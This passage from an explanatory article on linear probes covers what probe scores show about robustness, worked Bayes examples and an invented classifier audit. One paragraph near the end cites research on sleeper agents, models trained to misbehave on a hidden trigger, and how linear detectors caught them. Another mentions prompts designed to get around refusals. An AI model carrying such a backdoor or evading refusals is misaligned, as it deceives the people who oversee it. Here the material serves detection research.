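Always choosing the weights with the lower ImageNet accuracy is a tougher baseline, and it would have been right in 90 of the 135 cases (67%). The markers' predictions differed from that rule on only one architecture, so most of their success comes from the second set of weights usually transferring worse. In their favour, on the five architectures where the markers made no prediction, each set of weights transferred better about half the time. But on the three vision transformers, the markers were right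 in only 12 of 27 cases.

The markers are also meaningful only for comparing networks with similar in-distribution accuracy, because untrained networks have a high effective dimension but transfer poorly. When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes and corrupted the images with noise or blur, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor.

All the tests on new classes measured transfer by the accuracy of a linear probe fitted to the new data, so the markers predict one probe score from measurements on other data. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network instead, the two sets of weights ended up about equally accurate, although the first set sometimes learned faster early on.

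## What a probe result can show about robustness

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to the bird classifier's hidden features, finds that the probe identifies the type of bird 90% of the time, and concludes that the classifier will work well on images with new backgrounds. This conclusion depends on four premises.

1. The features contain the information, so some linear function of φ(x) predicts the type of bird on held-out pictures.
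2. The same function still predicts it once the backgrounds change.
3. The network uses the information, so changing it would change the output.
4. The readout uses it correctly, with enough weight against everything else in the features to give the right answer on the new pictures.

An ordinary probe score supports only the claim that the information is present in the features. The information may not stay decodable on new data, as when the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested missed most of the harmful requests in new collections. The network may not use it, as BERT apparently did not use phrase boundaries when the word it had to predict was visible in the input. Or the readout may use it badly, as the bird classifier's does when the background contributes more to the output than the shape.

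The premise about correct use nearly makes the others redundant, because if the readout gives the right answers on the new pictures, the network is robust to that change, whatever a probe scores. Checking whether a probe keeps working also requires labelled pictures with new backgrounds, and anyone who has those can test the network on them directly. A probe is therefore rarely the best way to find out whether a finished network is robust to a change if one can collect examples of it. It is more useful for finding out why a network fails, or for judging an encoder that has no readout for the task yet.

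*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* proposes a definition that helps to keep these claims apart. A property y is linearly represented at layer l of a model, over a distribution D of inputs, if there are weights V and a constant vector c such that

E_{x∼D} [ loss( V φ_l(x) + c, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε,

where ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. The claim has no definite meaning until someone names the model, the layer, the property and the distribution. Robustness involves a second distribution, D′, and a probe transfers only if a single V and c work on both. The survey treats it as a separate claim that the network acts on the property, and argues that much of the literature runs the two together.

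### What each test supports

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on held-out ordinary data | A linear function can predict the label from the features | Whether training put the information there, and whether the probe relies on a shortcut |
| Comparison with an untrained copy, a control task or a text-only classifier | The score exceeds what that particular baseline can explain | Whether the probe works on other data, and whether the network uses the information |
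| Same probe on shifted data | The probe's direction stays predictive under this shift | Whether the network uses that direction |
| Probe refitted to shifted data | The features still contain the information after the shift | Whether one set of weights works before and after, and whether the readout has it |
| Intervention on the hidden state | Changing the information changes the output | Whether the network uses it correctly under the shift |
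| Network's own accuracy on shifted data | The network is robust to this shift | Other shifts, and the cause of any failure |

Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method's limitations. One of them is that a bare score has no scale. Belinkov asks whether 87.8 is high or low, and recommends setting a lower and an upper bound for comparison. The measure that Garg used on the small transformers combines the two bounds,

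share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

with simple inputs setting the floor and the full input setting the ceiling. Garg also applied it to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. On one dataset, a probe for how precisely the data measure a gene's activity had an R² of 0.81, but the number of molecules read from each cell predicted 0.60 without the model. On another dataset the probe reached only 0.57, with a floor of 0.13. The shares recovered were 57% and 52%, so two scores that look far apart represent about the same achievement.

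*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single probe direction does not test whether a model needs the information the probe reads, and recommends fitting a new probe afterwards to check what remains. In its experiments, erasing a whole subspace left no linear probe able to recover the information, and the models did depend on it. In every pretrained model it tested, the layer with the best probe score was not the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage, so picking a layer by probe score can mean intervening at the wrong layer. Barez and colleagues add that a model may behave normally after a deletion because it holds the same information elsewhere.

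Belinkov contrasts two studies that reached different conclusions about whether models use the features that probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's hidden states. This had little effect on the model's general performance but improved it on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. They concluded that probes can identify features that a model uses. Elazar and colleagues found that a high probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the feature. The two results are compatible, because probes can find features that a model uses without doing so every time.

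*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence by whether it comes from observing a model, intervening on it, or establishing what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. If a probe on a layer predicts when a model will refuse a request, this shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the hidden states changes how often the model refuses, this shows that they affect refusal on the prompts tested, but not on new prompts designed to get around refusals. Even evidence that a model uses a feature therefore can't replace a test on shifted data.

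In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They classified claims by verbs such as "encodes", which many authors may use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of wrong findings.

### How much a pass should change an estimate

A test is informative to the extent that robust and fragile models get different results on it. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 30% of a laboratory's models are robust to some shift, and that 95% of the robust models and 90% of the fragile ones pass a probe test on ordinary held-out data. The pass rates are close because fragile models often have good features too, and because a probe can pass by using a shortcut. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that passes is robust is

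(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 31%.

Now suppose that 80% of the robust models and 20% of the fragile ones pass when the same probe has to work on shifted data. After a pass, the probability is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

The effect of a pass depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 1.06 for the first test and 4 for the second. Matching one pass of the second test would take 26 passes of the first, even if the results were independent. The results would not be independent, because probes on neighbouring layers of the same network give largely the same results.

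Whether the shifted test can have a ratio as high as 4 depends on the data used to fit the probe. As in the bird example, a last-layer probe fitted to the original training data tends to fail where the readout fails, while one refitted to balanced data can succeed there. On Waterbirds, refitting the final layer raised worst-group accuracy to at least 88% in all eight training configurations, however low it had been before. With a refitted probe and a pass mark of 85%, all eight would have passed, so the test could not have shown which networks were more robust.

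### An audit of an imaginary classifier

Comparing several scores can show whether the readout is faulty, the features are poor, or the probe has taken a shortcut. For example, an imaginary network judges from a photograph whether a parcel is damaged. At one depot, staff put damaged parcels on a green mat and intact ones on a grey mat 95% of the time. An auditor has a large set of ordinary photographs from this depot and takes 800 new ones, choosing the mat under each parcel at random. Half the parcels are damaged. The auditor uses 400 of the new photographs to refit the probe and keeps the other 400 for testing. All probes read the last hidden layer and predict damage.

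The table gives invented scores for three networks with the same architecture.

| Measurement | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, ordinary photographs | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Network, random mats | 54% | 52% | 90% |
| Probe fitted to ordinary photographs, tested on ordinary photographs | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Same probe, random mats | 54% | 52% | 55% |
| Probe refitted to random mats, tested on random mats | 90% | 60% | 90% |
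| Same refitting on an untrained copy, random mats | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Diagnosis | Faulty readout | Poor features | Probe shortcut |

The ordinary probe scores 95% on all three networks. Testing that probe on random mats doesn't distinguish the networks either, because in each case the probe has learned to rely on the mat.

Network A has a faulty final layer. A probe refitted on the network's features reaches 90% accuracy on photographs with random mats, but the network's own final layer reaches only 54%. Since the probe has the same form as the final layer, the auditor can copy the probe's weights into that layer and get a network that is right 90% of the time on such photographs.

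In network B, refitting gives 60%, compared with 58% for the untrained copy. With 400 test photographs, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A new final layer would not help much. Before retraining the encoder, the auditor should fit the probe to more photographs and try earlier layers, which may contain signs of damage that are missing from the last one.

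Network C works well with random mats, and only the original probe fails. This could happen if the network had learned from many depots while the auditor fitted the probe to photographs from one. An auditor who looked only at the probe's drop from 95% to 55% would reject a robust network. Network C also has the lowest score of the three on ordinary photographs, because the other two score higher by relying on the mat.

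The diagnosis covers only a change of mat. Testing the network under dim lighting or with a different camera would require separate photographs, and a network could pass one test and fail another.

### The case for probes

In the audit, the probes show that networks A and B need different repairs, while the networks' own accuracy shows only that both fail. Refitting a probe takes one pass of 400 photographs through a frozen network and a quick fit. Retraining an encoder takes far more computation, and would be unnecessary for network A.

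Ravulapalli and Chadha used a probe to correct a language model's answers. They pushed a hidden state towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's, then let the model finish its computation. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% on their task of recalling assignments from the prompt. The correction needed no new training of the model, but it doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the direction they pushed along.

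The same method slightly lowered accuracy early in training, from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000. At that stage, pushing towards the true answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer repaired 56. The two methods differ only when the probe is wrong, so the probe's mistakes account for the whole gap.

In a review of probing, Belinkov found few cases in which it had led to better models. In one, the designers of a question-answering system let its lower layers process the question and the passage separately, based on evidence, some of it from probes, that those layers handle local patterns in text. Final-layer retraining, which appeared in the same year as the review, is a stronger example because the probe itself becomes part of the repaired network.

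Researchers disagree about whether a useful probe also needs a causal explanation. Barez and colleagues think a detector can be useful without one. They cite work on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, even though its makers had fitted it without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Joshi and colleagues respond to a similar view, that success on well-chosen practical tasks is enough. They point out that such success may not carry over. A probe can solve the chosen task for a reason that no longer holds in deployment.

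Barez and colleagues are right that a detector can work without reading anything the model uses, but it has to keep working when the data change. A high score on familiar data is poor evidence that it will. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in a new set of alarming-sounding prompts, and recommends that anyone deploying such a probe recalibrate it and measure false alarms on their own data. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which a finding should transfer. That would help, but those assumptions concern how the data vary, and checking them may be as hard as testing the probe on more kinds of data.

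Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for deciding what to examine further, but not for evaluating whether a model is safe. This division is sensible if users of a probe investigate when it flags a problem and do not conclude that the model is safe when it flags nothing.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

In a well-known case, linear probes on an Othello model failed because of how the discs were labelled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that probes trained to classify each disc as black or white were 62% to 75% accurate. When researchers relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. In Garg's comparison, the linear probe for absolute colours was 74% accurate, below the 80% reached by a classifier that knew only who had placed each disc and ignored all later captures. Someone relying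 on that probe alone would have concluded that the model had no usable representation of the board.

A probe's score also depends on the shape of the features. The survey cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced, a linear classifier can identify every day without error by giving each day a score that peaks at its own position. But a linear regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 can explain at most 66% of the variance, because days 1 and 7 are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues also mention the problem of superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. Linear probes can then fail even though the layer represents each feature linearly.

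Failures like these weaken the evidence from a low score. In the invented example with ordinary data, a failed test would lower the probability of robustness from 30% to 18%. If one probe in five fails for reasons unrelated to the model, such as badly chosen labels or too few examples, the pass rates drop to 76% and 72%. The probability of robustness is then still 31% after a pass, but 27% after a failure, so a failure hardly counts against the model.

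A low score is more informative when the probe is fitted to the last hidden layer and predicts the network's own task labels. The readout is a linear function of that layer's features, so if the network is accurate on shifted data, some linear function of them must be equally accurate. If a probe fitted on plenty of shifted examples still does badly, that is good evidence that the network will do badly too. If the probe scores lower than the network on the same examples, as with network C, the problem must be in how the probe was fitted.
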